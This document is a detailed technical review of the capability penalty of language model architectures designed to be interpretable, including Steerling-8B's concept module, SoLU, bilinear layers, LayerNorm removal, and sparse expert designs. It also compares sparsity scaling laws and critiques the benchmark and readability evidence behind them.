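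The second result may arise because the remainder matters most during training. Guide Labs stops gradients from the language-modelling loss from flowing back through the predicted discovered concepts, so without a remainder, less of the gradient would reach the body of the transformer. If so, a developer could train with a remainder and switch it off before deployment, which would close the uninterpreted pathway around the concepts with little loss of performance. Several benchmarks would not be enough to test this properly, because a small average effect could hide a large effect on particular inputs.

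### Steerling-8B against other models

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, a diffusion model, on 1.2 trillion tokens, then on another 150 billion with more mathematics and code, using about 7.6 × 10²² FLOPs in total. Madsen and colleagues compare it on seven benchmarks with six open models of similar size, all of which had more training compute. One of the benchmarks, GSM8K, consists of school-level math word problems.

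| Model | Compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average of seven benchmarks | GSM8K | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | About 2 | 48.2 | 13.1 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | About 2 | 49.3 | 17.4 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | About 2 | 61.8 | 70.3 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | About 4 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | About 5 | 60.4 | 46.4 | 62.8 |
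| Llama 3 8B | About 16 | 60.0 | 48.7 | 61.9 |

Steerling-8B's results are respectable for its training budget, though it scores about 11% below the six peers' average of 57.8. Madsen and colleagues' claim that it is ahead of the models trained on comparable budgets is true only of Llama 2 and DeepSeek. LLaDA, also a diffusion model, used about the same compute as those two and scored 10 points higher than Steerling-8B.

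Steerling-8B's lead over Llama 2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from GSM8K. On the other six benchmarks, it is slightly behind both. Its GSM8K score was 14.0 before the final stage of training and rose to 44.1 in a trial with 10 billion extra tokens, half of them mathematical. The choice of training text therefore probably explains the lead.

The comparison is a poor measure of the interpretability penalty because the models also differ in their data, their training methods and, in most cases, whether they use diffusion. These differences can have large effects. In the final stage of Steerling-8B's training, Guide Labs increased the number of training tokens by only an eighth, but also corrected the earlier overuse of hidden text and changed the data mixture. The model's average on a slightly different set of seven benchmarks rose from 32.1 to 42.4, with the concept module in place throughout.

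A direct test of the module's effect on performance would compare Steerling-8B with a second 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data and schedule but without the module. Madsen and colleagues report no such model. Pretraining Steerling-8B took about three weeks on 320 A100 chips, so the expense is an understandable reason not to train another. Without that comparison, the benchmark results show that a model with a concept module can be useful, but not how much better it would have been without the module.

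### Whether larger models are more readable

More surprisingly, Guide Labs claims that its models become more interpretable as they grow. Madsen and colleagues track four measures of interpretability, fit a trend to each using small models with a concept module, and extrapolate the trends to Steerling-8B.

| Measure | What it tests | Predicted for Steerling-8B | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | Whether the module detects the labelled concepts | 0.002 | 0.002 |
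| Independence loss (lower is better) | Whether labelled and discovered concepts overlap | 2.19 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution (at most 1) | The share of the prediction that runs through concepts | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Concept alignment (1 to 5) | Whether a concept's vector favours words that match its name | 3.87 | 3.77 |

All four improved with compute among the small models, and three of the four forecasts were close. The fourth was too pessimistic. But compute explained only 50 to 73% of the variation between checkpoints. In August 2026, Guide Labs published a better fit, which treats the number of parameters P and the number of training tokens D separately:

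m = e ± (A/P^α + B/D^β)

Here *m* is the measure and *e* is the value it approaches with scale. The share of variation explained rose from 49–75% to 62–94%. Larger models detected concepts better and kept labelled and discovered concepts more distinct, while more training text mainly improved the match between a concept's vector and its name. A developer with a fixed budget must therefore choose which kind of readability to favour, and the best choice may not give the lowest loss.

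Training Steerling-8B on more text did not reliably improve its concept module. The alignment score peaked at about 4 in the first third of pretraining and then fell. The concept loss dropped early and then rose slowly, while the independence loss rose sharply in the final third. Madsen and colleagues attribute this last rise to training schedules that became too demanding late in the run, and the final training stage partly reversed it. A forecast based on small runs that trained smoothly won't predict problems like these.

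Concept loss is a limited measure because a low value is easy to achieve when nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given chunk. Guide Labs reports a more informative figure in its Steerling-8B announcement, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting labelled concepts. This means that a passage containing a concept gets a higher score for that concept than a passage without it about 96% of the time.

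Concept contribution, the measure closest to the question of how much the model relies on its uninterpreted pathway, can be misleading too. For each token, it compares the absolute sizes of the three terms in the logit:

(|k̂·W*y*| + |û·W*y*|) / (|k̂·W*y*| + |û·W*y*| + |ε·W*y*|)

Suppose the labelled concepts add 10 to a logit, the discovered concepts subtract 9, and the remainder adds 1. The measure is then 95%, although the remainder supplies half of the final value of 2. Even with a share of 88%, a small contribution from the remainder could determine which of two tokens the model prefers when the decision is close. The 88% also includes discovered concepts, which have no human label until somebody examines them.

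Human raters scored the names of the labelled concepts fairly highly. Guide Labs showed them the words most characteristic of a concept and asked them to rate possible names for it without knowing where the names came from. The library's names scored 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. The sample was small, with eight raters and 34 concepts. In an earlier phase, people judged that the characteristic words formed a recognisable concept in only 55% of cases, and called 17% incoherent.

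The four measures don't cover the body of the transformer, so the finding that interpretability improves with scale applies only to the concepts just before the output. The rest of the network may still become harder to understand as it grows, as is commonly expected.

### Using concepts to control the model

A readable concept is more valuable if changing it changes the model's behaviour. Madsen and colleagues tested this by steering, or pushing the model towards a chosen concept while it writes. They added the concept's vector to the internal state at a range of transformer layers. A language model then rated the text from 0 to 2 both for how strongly it expressed the concept and for quality. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either is low.

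| Method | Concept | Quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after pretraining | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Prompting, after pretraining | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after the final training stage | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Putting the concept's name and description in the prompt gave the best overall score. Steering expressed the concept more strongly but made the writing worse, and before the final training stage about a third of the concepts did not respond at any strength. Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to steering. In a smaller trial, this training left benchmark scores almost unchanged. The training brought steering roughly level with the earlier result for prompting, but Madsen and colleagues give no prompting score for the final model, so prompting might have improved as well.

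Guide Labs also did not compare its method with post-hoc steering of a dense model in these tests. That comparison matters because researchers can already find steering directions in finished models without affecting capability. Guide Labs argues that its directions are better because the model uses them to make predictions, which is plausible but needs a direct test.

Because the logit splits exactly, a concept can be removed by subtracting its contribution. This lowers the logits of the words the concept favours, but also raises those of the words it disfavours. When Madsen and colleagues suppressed a concept for publishing in this way, unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoint" became more likely, so they now subtract only the positive contributions.

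*Interpretability without actionability* (2026), an outside study, tested Steerling-8B, whose concept activations a user can set to chosen values, and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an ordinary dense model. It concludes that mechanistic methods could not correct the models' errors, even though the internal representations were nearly perfect. But the paper describes all 33,732 of Steerling-8B's labelled concepts as medical, when the library also covers subjects such as law, philosophy and technology. The negative result may therefore be partly due to a poor match between the available concepts and the errors to be corrected.

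## Changes to neurons, layers and experts that are reported to cost little

Concept modules leave the body of the transformer unchanged, but other researchers have replaced its neurons, layers or experts with versions that should be easier to analyse. Most of them report a performance penalty of a few per cent or less, and one reports a gain. These figures are mostly credible for the model sizes tested, but few of the researchers have carefully checked how much more interpretable their networks became.

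### SoLU and the features it hid

Anthropic made an early attempt at large scale. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed only the function that MLP neurons apply to their inputs. Many transformers use GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is approximately x · sigmoid(1.7x), where the sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With GeLU, each neuron's output depends only on its own input. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, replaces the sigmoid with a function of the whole layer:

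SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x), where softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The softmax values add up to 1, so when one neuron's value rises, the others' values fall. In a layer of four neurons, an input of (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). SoLU also shrinks the spread-out input more when both inputs have the same length. It preserves 71% of the length of (2, 0, 0, 0) but only 25% of the length of (1, 1, 1, 1). A feature spread over many neurons, as in superposition, therefore comes out weak, which favors giving each feature its own neuron.

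The neurons became much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller, and the drop in performance was greater for larger models. If both kinds of model are trained on the same amount of text, matching an ordinary model's performance takes about 1.4 to 2 times as much compute.

Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm after the SoLU. LayerNorm is a standard transformer component that rescales a vector:

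LN(x) = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, and γ and β are learned. This normalization removed the penalty. Elhage and colleagues trained models from about 10 million to 50 billion parameters, and at every size the new version performed like an ordinary model 0.95 to 1.05 times its size. The difference in loss was usually within 0.01 nats, and training slowed by less than 1%. The SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions, with no overall trend across the benchmarks. The ordinary models had an advantage because the settings had been chosen for them, and the SoLU models had not been tuned.

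To measure readability, team members spent a minute or two per neuron looking at about 20 passages that activated it strongly, searching for a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. They tested 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model a neuron came from. In models of up to 40 layers, the share of neurons that passed rose from about 35% to 60% with SoLU. In the 50-billion-parameter model, it rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of five neurons that could easily be chance. One suggested explanation for the smaller gain is that neurons in larger models represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the two designs, so competition between neurons can't fully explain the improvement.

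#### How LayerNorm restored superposition

LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation, so making a vector ten times smaller doesn't change the result. The softmax denominator is the same for every neuron in the layer, and LayerNorm cancels it:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

The softmax denominator makes the neurons compete. The LayerNorm cancels the denominator's effect on what the rest of the network receives, so it changes only the pre-LayerNorm activations that researchers inspect. The exponential still boosts strong activations relative to weak ones, which may be why more neurons looked readable. But a feature spread over many neurons can now pass through the SoLU as small activations, which the LayerNorm then enlarges.

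Elhage and colleagues found signs that the models were doing this. One neuron seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts. A team member sorted about a thousand passages by whether they fit this description. Among the weaker activations, unrelated passages were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The sorting was informal and not blinded, although the team thought the effect was too striking to be bias. They concluded that SoLU makes some features easier to read but may make others harder to find, and that anyone who looked only at the SoLU activations could wrongly believe they had understood everything. Like the remainder term in a concept module, the small activations are an uninterpreted pathway, and the near-zero penalty applies only to models that have this pathway.

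In a later note, Elhage and colleagues also became more pessimistic about their readability test. The test shows only the passages that activate a neuron most strongly, and further experiments suggested that these are a poor guide to what the neuron's weaker activations mean, at least once researchers design models to do well on the test. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic instead used dictionary learning, the method behind sparse autoencoders, and examined features over their full range of activation. SoLU's results suggest a reason for the change, which is that if a model needs superposition to perform well, researchers have to leave it in place and untangle it afterwards.

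### Bilinear layers and tensor transformers

Bilinear layers don't try to prevent superposition. They make a layer's arithmetic simple enough to analyse from the weights alone. In an ordinary MLP layer, the effect of a weight depends on which neurons are active, and therefore on the input. Many current models use a variant called SwiGLU, in which two weight matrices, W and V, read the same input. One result passes through a curved function called swish, and the layer then multiplies the two results entry by entry. A bilinear layer leaves out the curved function:

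SwiGLU: P(Wx ⊙ swish(Vx))
Bilinear: P(Wx ⊙ Vx)

Here ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication and P is the output matrix. Every output of a bilinear layer is a weighted sum of products of two inputs, which can be written as xᵀQx. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, compute Q from the weights for any output they want to explain, and then split it into independent parts:

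xᵀQx = Σ λᵢ (vᵢ · x)²

Each vᵢ is a pattern in the input, and λᵢ determines how strongly that pattern raises or lowers the output. For example, if the output is x₁x₂, the formula gives ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². The first pattern raises the output when the two inputs agree, and the second lowers it when they differ. If the features are 0 or 1, x₁x₂ is exactly their AND.

In small networks that classify handwritten digits, a handful of these patterns accounted for nearly all the accuracy, and many looked like recognisable strokes. Pearce and colleagues also attempted a public challenge to work out the secret rule a network had learned for labelling images. Earlier solvers had needed the training data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and found the rule from one pattern in its weights. The method did not work on the challenge's original network, because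 its layers were not bilinear.

Language models were harder to interpret. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, Pearce and colleagues found a small circuit that reverses the expected sentiment after the word "not". They first had to use sparse autoencoders to identify the layer's input and output features. A bilinear layer shows how features interact, but researchers still need another method to identify the features.

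The performance penalty was small. Pearce and colleagues compared models of about 30 million parameters, also trained on children's stories.

| What was held equal | Bilinear loss | SwiGLU loss |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1.337 | 1.321 |
| Training time | 1.337 | 1.336 |

The SwiGLU model reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less data. The bilinear model ran fast enough to make up for this, but better-optimised SwiGLU code could remove that advantage. Pearce and colleagues report the same pattern at every model size they tried.

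A developer might also convert a finished model. The swish function has an adjustable setting, β, and becomes a straight line when β is zero. Pearce and colleagues gradually lowered β to zero in TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens, during the first 120 million tokens of extra training. After another 280 million tokens, the loss was about 0.05 nats higher than that of a copy given the same extra training without the change, and the gap was still shrinking. In the earlier example with a reducible loss of 1.0, a gap of that size corresponded to about 1.4 times the compute. The conversion used only about 0.013% as many tokens as the original training.

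#### Making attention bilinear too

*Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, a forum post, extends the idea to attention. Ordinary attention uses a softmax to set how much each token draws on earlier ones. The bilinear version instead multiplies two sets of attention scores together. Nearly the whole network then consists of additions and multiplications. This structure, known as a tensor network, lets researchers analyse several layers as one mathematical object.

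The author trained four models of about 500 million parameters on web text, with every combination of SwiGLU or bilinear MLPs and ordinary or bilinear attention, and measured how long each took to reach a loss of 3.0 nats. Changing the MLPs made almost no difference. The model with both bilinear MLPs and bilinear attention needed about 4% more data and had about 10% more parameters. If the extra parameters increase the arithmetic per token by a similar proportion, the model needed about 14% more compute, which is near the pessimistic end of the author's range of 15% worse to 10% better.

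Even that range is provisional. Softmax attention ran much faster in the experiment because optimised code for it already exists, and the author adjusted for this by assuming equal time per step. Bilinear attention can in principle need less arithmetic on very long texts, because the amount can grow in proportion to the text's length instead of its square, but it is also less expressive. The tensor models did much worse at about the size of the smallest GPT-2, which the author attributes to reusing settings tuned for softmax attention at that size. An improvement between the two sizes is therefore not good evidence that the penalty shrinks with scale.

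A tensor network can still be hard to understand. Each bilinear MLP can double the degree of the polynomial that the network computes, so ten in a row can produce terms that multiply 1,024 inputs together. The author accepts that listing the terms would fail for this reason, and expects that training such a model to be as interpretable as possible would reduce its capability further. The 4% is therefore better understood as the drop in performance from making a network suit certain mathematical tools than as the drop from making it readable.

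### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

LayerNorm also makes ordinary transformers harder to analyse, because each component's effect on the output depends on what every other component writes to the residual stream. Suppose an attention head writes a vector that would add 2 to the logit of "Paris" without LayerNorm. The final LayerNorm divides the stream by its standard deviation, so the head adds 0.5 if the standard deviation is 4, but only 0.25 if larger vectors from other layers raise it to 8.

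Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, removed this dependence from a trained model by replacing each standard deviation with a fixed number. For the smallest GPT-2, this took 500 million tokens of extra training. The loss rose by about 0.05 nats, and accuracy on the HellaSwag benchmark fell by half a percentage point.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four GPT-2 models, which have up to 1.5 billion parameters. Removing every LayerNorm at once ruins a model, so they removed them one at a time and trained the model after each removal to let the loss recover. They also had to add a penalty to keep the standard deviation similar from token to token. An earlier version without this penalty worked on the smallest model but not on larger ones.

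Removing the LayerNorms raised the loss on web text by 0.067 nats for the smallest model and 0.025 for the largest, compared with models that had the same extra training but kept them. With the conversion formula from earlier and Hoffmann and colleagues' floor of 1.69 nats, those gaps correspond to roughly 1.4 and 1.2 times the compute. These multipliers are rough because the floor for this text may be different. More training didn't close the gap. The number of training steps needed rose from 300 to 800 as the models grew twelvefold, which suggests the procedure itself would be practical for larger models.

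A more serious problem is that the modified models were overconfident. This was partly because certain neurons in the last MLP layer, which normally adjust the model's confidence through the final LayerNorm, had no effect once that LayerNorm was removed. On the Pile, a broad collection of text, the largest model's average loss jumped from 2.4 nats to 130, while its median loss rose only from 1.01 to 1.09. A tiny number of sequences caused the jump, and it disappeared when Baroni and colleagues left out text containing tokens absent from the fine-tuning data. A developer would have to fix such failures before using a model like this, even if the typical penalty is small.

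Removing LayerNorm made the model easier to interpret, but only in limited ways. Researchers often estimate a component's direct effect on the output by treating the final LayerNorm as a fixed scale. In the original small GPT-2, these estimates were off by about half the true effect on average, and without LayerNorm they were exact. But attribution patching, another common shortcut, which estimates what would happen if one activation changed, was no more accurate than before. Removing LayerNorm also leaves the MLP neurons and attention heads as they were, including any superposition in them.

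### Experts made of one linear neuron

Unlike the changes described so far, which save little or no arithmetic, mixture-of-experts models save a great deal, and they may also be somewhat more readable as a side effect. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) tested how well small classifiers could detect a concept from a network's neurons. In mixture-of-experts models, a classifier could often detect the concept almost perfectly from a single neuron. In dense models, classifiers did much worse with one neuron and improved as they used more, which is consistent with the concept being spread over many neurons.

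Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, shrinks each expert to a single neuron, as Ternovtsii and Bilak did, and also removes its activation function. The layer works as follows:

1. A small matrix compresses the layer's input, z, into a query of 128 numbers.
2. In each of 16 parallel channels, a gating network uses the query to compute two short lists of scores. Every neuron corresponds to one entry from each list, and its score is their sum. A channel with 10,000 neurons therefore needs only 200 scores.
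3. Each channel selects the eight neurons with the highest scores.
4. Each selected neuron takes the dot product of z with its input weights, multiplies it by its own score g, and adds that multiple of its output vector to the result.

The output of a channel is

Σ gᵢ · (wᵢ(in) · z) · wᵢ(out)

where the sum covers only the selected neurons. Once the scores are known, the layer is a simple linear map. The scores are themselves linear in z, so each selected neuron multiplies two linear functions of the input, much like a neuron in a bilinear layer. The remaining nonlinearity comes from the choice of neurons. In the largest models, each layer has about 160,000 neurons, and each token uses 128 of them.

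Schug used the IsoFLOP method to compare this layer with two dense designs, an ordinary mixture of experts, and an earlier single-neuron design called PEER. The four compute budgets ranged from 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and the largest models had 4 billion parameters. At equal compute, the new layer had lower perplexity than the other designs. Schug plots the margins but doesn't tabulate them, and calls the results "competitive" in the main text but an improvement in the abstract. The settings came from a search on a dense SwiGLU model, so tuning probably didn't favour the new design.

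In this design, leaving out the activation function makes the layer easier to analyse and also improves its predictions. At the largest budget, a model with 1.2 billion parameters reached a perplexity of 18.2 without an activation function. Adding one raised the perplexity to between 20.6 and 21.1, depending on the function, which is an increase in loss of 0.13 to 0.15 nats.

The evidence is still far from frontier scale. Schug's largest compute budget equals the smallest that Hoffmann and colleagues used for their scaling laws, and Steerling-8B used about 13,000 times as much. Schug also acknowledges that the comparison did not match hardware time. The hardware overhead should be smaller than for weight sparsity, because the chip fetches whole vectors of weights instead of isolated ones, but it could still cancel the advantage. All 4 billion parameters must also stay in memory, even though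 each token uses very few of them.

The evidence on readability is weaker than the evidence on loss. Schug studied a separate four-layer model trained on children's stories. The scores of the selected neurons identify the linear map that the layer applies to a token, so tokens with similar scores are processed similarly. Names clustered near pronouns, and punctuation marks formed their own clusters. The layer processed "dog" much like other animals, but the nearest matches for "wore" had no apparent connection. Schug also ran the model on prompts such as "The turtle was" while substituting the neuron scores from a prompt about a different noun. This moved the prediction partway towards the adjective associated with that other noun.

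These results show that the choice of neurons reflects meaning. But Schug did not test whether each neuron has a single meaning, or run the same analysis on a dense model, whose activations might form similar clusters. The attention layers are also unchanged. The design is therefore good evidence that simplifying a layer's arithmetic need not increase loss at small scale, but only suggestive evidence that doing so makes a model more interpretable.

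### Monet and MoE-X

Two other expert designs are meant to give each neuron or expert a single meaning. *A research bet on SAE-like expert architectures* says they are appealing because they could build in the large pool of small, rarely active units that sparse autoencoders are meant to recover after training.

*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) presents a transformer with 262,144 experts in each layer. Storing separate weights for that many experts would take far too much memory, so the design decomposes the experts so that the total number of parameters grows only with the square root of the number of experts. Park and colleagues motivate the design by noting that sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly, which harms performance if the reconstruction replaces the original.

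*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoE-X, a mixture of experts designed to have wide layers with few active neurons. In the paper's experiments with dense chess models, widening the MLP layers made the neurons easier to interpret, and limiting how many were active usually helped too. A mixture of experts can combine the two because it is equivalent to one very wide MLP layer in which most neurons are inactive. MoE-X has eight large experts, and each token uses two of them. The experts use ReLU, which leaves many neurons at exactly zero. The router estimates from each expert's weights how many of its neurons a token would activate, and picks the two experts that would activate the fewest.

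Chess is a useful test because anyone can check how a model represents the board against the real board. Yang and colleagues trained eight-layer models to predict the text of game records, and gave every design the same number of active parameters. They measured coverage, which is how well the best single neuron detects each property of the board, and reconstruction, which is how well the neurons together reveal the board's state. Higher scores are better on both measures.

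| Design | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GPT-2 style | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, better of two versions | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

None of the designs performs meaningfully worse here. But SoLU and Monet, which were designed to be readable, scored below the dense model on both measures of readability. An ordinary mixture of experts, which wasn't designed to be readable, achieved nearly all of MoE-X's improvement in coverage. Most of MoE-X's further gain in reconstruction came from ReLU, which cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166, and the special router added little. However, ReLU alone doesn't explain the gain, because it made a dense model slightly less readable.

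The test covers one layer of small chess models, and Yang and colleagues were comparing rival designs with their own, so it doesn't settle whether Monet's experts are readable in language models. Yang and colleagues suspect that Monet does poorly because its experts share parts of their routing scores and so can't be selected independently. If they are right, Schug's layer may have the same weakness, since its neurons also share scores. Schug found that neurons with a score in common tend to be active together.

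For language, Yang and colleagues trained two sizes of each design on web text. MoE-X had a lower perplexity than GPT-2 (19.4 against 22.8 at the smaller size), but it also used more active parameters (180 million against 124 million at the smaller size, and 555 million against 354 million at the larger). Since all the models trained for the same number of steps, MoE-X used roughly 50% more compute, which accounts for part of its advantage over a dense model.

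The ordinary mixture of experts is a fairer baseline because it has the same number of active parameters as MoE-X. On OpenWebText, MoE-X was 0.06 nats worse than this baseline at the smaller size and 0.04 nats better at the larger. Across four test sets and two sizes, it did better in three comparisons and worse in five, which is consistent with a small penalty or none. At least in the chess experiments, MoE-X started from the weights of a dense model, so its own training steps may not account for all the compute used.

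For language, Yang and colleagues measured readability by having one language model describe what activates a neuron and another predict from that description which passages would activate it. The smaller MoE-X roughly matched a sparse autoencoder trained on the smaller GPT-2, and the larger MoE-X did better. They also point out that running GPT-2 on the autoencoder's reconstruction worsened its perplexity from 22.8 to 31.6, whereas MoE-X needs no reconstruction. This is a fair argument about how faithful the explanations are, but it doesn't bear on capability, since studying GPT-2 with an autoencoder leaves GPT-2 unchanged.

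### The designs compared

These designs simplify different parts of the network, and only the tensor transformer simplifies attention, so a lower figure in the table doesn't necessarily mean a better trade-off. A developer could combine several of the changes, but the total penalty might not equal the sum of the separate ones. SoLU's penalty, for instance, depended entirely on whether a LayerNorm followed it.

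| Constraint | Largest scale compared | What was held equal | Measured penalty | Uninterpreted pathway left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU alone | Preliminary runs | Model size | Performs like a model 30–50% smaller | Attention, and neurons that still mix features |
| SoLU with extra LayerNorm | 50 billion parameters | Model size and settings | About 0.01 nats either way | Small activations that LayerNorm enlarges |
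| Bilinear MLPs, trained from scratch | About 30 million parameters in the published figures | Data, then training time | 0.016 nats at equal data, almost none at equal time | Superposed features, softmax attention |
| Bilinear MLPs, converted after training | 1.1 billion parameters | Extra training | About 0.05 nats, still shrinking | Superposed features, softmax attention |
| Tensor transformer | About 500 million parameters | Final loss | About 4% more data, 10% more parameters | Superposed features, some normalisation |
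| LayerNorm removed | 1.5 billion parameters | Extra training | 0.01–0.07 nats on web text, with rare severe failures | MLP neurons and attention unchanged |
| Single-neuron linear experts | 4 billion parameters, 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs | Training FLOPs, but not hardware time | None; lower perplexity | Attention, and neurons of unknown meaning |
| Monet | Eight-layer chess models | Active parameters | None | Attention, and experts that may mix features |
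| MoE-X | 555 million active parameters | Active parameters, against an ordinary mixture of experts | From 0.06 nats worse to 0.04 better on OpenWebText | Attention, and neurons that still mix features |

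## Whether the penalty grows or shrinks with scale

For most readable designs, published comparisons with dense models cover only a few sizes, too few to show a trend. Weight sparsity is better documented because researchers have studied it for years as a way to make models more efficient. They found that a network with a given share of zero weights needs about the same multiple of a dense network's compute at every size. However, their networks had far more connections than OpenAI's readable ones, and they did not test whether a person could understand how the networks worked.

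### Scaling laws for sparse networks

Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, trained 48 language models and 112 image models in which 0%, 50%, 75% or 87.5% of the weights were zero. The language models had up to 85 million nonzero weights. On a logarithmic plot of loss against the number of nonzero weights, each level of sparsity gave a nearly parallel line. The formula they fitted is

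L = (a(1 − S)^b + c) · N^(−β) + (d/D)^δ + E

S is the share of weights at zero, N is the number of nonzero weights, D is the amount of training data and E is the irreducible loss. The other letters are constants. Sparsity affects only the bracket, which contains neither N nor D. A sparse network therefore performs like a dense network whose size is N times a fixed gain:

gain(S) = ((a(1 − S)^b + c) / (a + c))^(−1/β)

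For the language models, a = 16.8, b = 0.722, c = 45.0 and β = 0.245. For a network with 4 billion weights, 75% of them zero, the bracket is 16.8 × 0.25^0.722 + 45.0 = 51.2, compared with 61.8 for a dense network. The ratio is 0.828, and raising it to the power −1/0.245 gives a gain of 2.16. The sparse network, with 1 billion nonzero weights, therefore matches a dense network with 2.16 billion weights trained on the same text. Ordinary hardware still multiplies by all 4 billion weights, including the zeros, so the sparse network needs 4/2.16, or 1.85, times as much arithmetic as the dense one. This multiplier would still be 1.85 for a network a thousand times larger with the same fraction of zeros.

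Frantar and colleagues checked the formula on a model with 2.3 billion weights, 75% of them zero. The model had nearly seven times as many nonzero weights as any language model used to fit the formula, and its loss was close to the prediction.

Two studies support the constant multiplier. *Compression Scaling Laws* (Frantar, Evci and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on larger, better-tuned models that predict the next token, as most current language models do. The gains were about 10% higher than before but again didn't depend on size. *The Journey Matters* (Jin, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) fitted a simpler law, in which a network that loses weights during training performs like a dense one with the same average number of nonzero weights. In runs of up to 4.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, at sparsities from 20% to 80%, the law's predictions were off by 0.016 nats on average. At 80% sparsity, the average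 is about 40% of the original weights, so ordinary hardware does about 2.5 times the arithmetic of an equally good dense model.

Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *When Data Is Scarce* that the multiplier is less stable when text is limited. They trained 500 models with up to 93.75% of the weights at zero, many of them on text repeated for up to 16 passes. For a fixed number of nonzero weights, more zeros lowered the loss at first, but the benefit then levelled off or slightly reversed. They think this is because very sparse networks have more total weights than they can make use of with limited text. In their fit, high sparsity also makes further increases in size less useful, so the penalty would grow. Moderate sparsity, by contrast, made repeated text useful for longer. They estimate that a network with 60 to 70% zeros can match the best dense model with about an eighth to a tenth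 of the training compute, but such a network is still far too dense to read.

| Weights at zero | Gain, 2023 study | Gain, 2025 study | Arithmetic on ordinary hardware, relative to an equally good dense model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.59 | 1.74 | 1.15 to 1.26 times |
| 75% | 2.16 | 2.49 | 1.6 to 1.85 times |
| 87.5% | 2.63 | – | 3 times |
| 99.9% (extrapolated) | 3.6 | – | About 280 times |

The last row is a long extrapolation, from 1 nonzero weight in 16 (93.75% sparsity) to 1 in 1,000 in OpenAI's sparsest models. Frantar and colleagues sometimes saw slightly worse results when they kept only 1 in 64, which their formula doesn't capture. The estimate of 280 falls within OpenAI's range of 100 to 1,000, but this is weak confirmation, because any gain between 1 and 10 would give an estimate in that range and the formula's gain never exceeds 3.65.

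At 99.9% sparsity, the law from Jin and colleagues implies a multiplier of only about 4, because OpenAI's networks start dense and have about a quarter of their weights on average over training. The two laws roughly agree at 80% sparsity but differ seventyfold at 99.9%. OpenAI's own figure clearly supports the higher estimate, but the disagreement shows that fits at moderate sparsity can establish little about readable networks.

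A network with a fixed share of zero weights also becomes harder to read as it grows. If each neuron has 10,000 possible inputs and 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, the neuron has 10 connections. In a network ten times wider, the same sparsity gives it 100, which are much harder to trace. Keeping it at 10 connections requires that only 1 weight in 10,000 be nonzero. The gain has almost reached its ceiling by then, so the formula's multiplier rises from about 280 to about 2,700. If readability depends on the number of connections per neuron, a law with a constant multiplier therefore implies a growing penalty on ordinary hardware. Chips that could skip the zeros efficiently would avoid most of this growth.

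### Reasons to expect the penalty to shrink

An add-on of constant size, such as Guide Labs' concept module, takes up a smaller share of a larger model. This can shrink the relative overhead towards zero, but it doesn't affect any capability the model loses because of how the constraint changes training.

Guide Labs' larger models separate labelled from discovered concepts more cleanly, and the company suggests this is because a wider network has more dimensions in which to keep concepts apart. The measurements fit that explanation, but the concept library stayed the same size while the models grew. The measurements would therefore look better with scale even if the models were learning unlabelled features faster than they gained dimensions.

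Sakana AI found a similar trend in ordinary language models trained with a penalty on active neurons. The average number of nonzero activations fell from 39 in a model with half a billion parameters to 24 in one with 2 billion. Larger models apparently tolerate this kind of sparsity better. However, Sakana AI used the penalty to make the models faster, and having few active neurons doesn't guarantee that each has one meaning.

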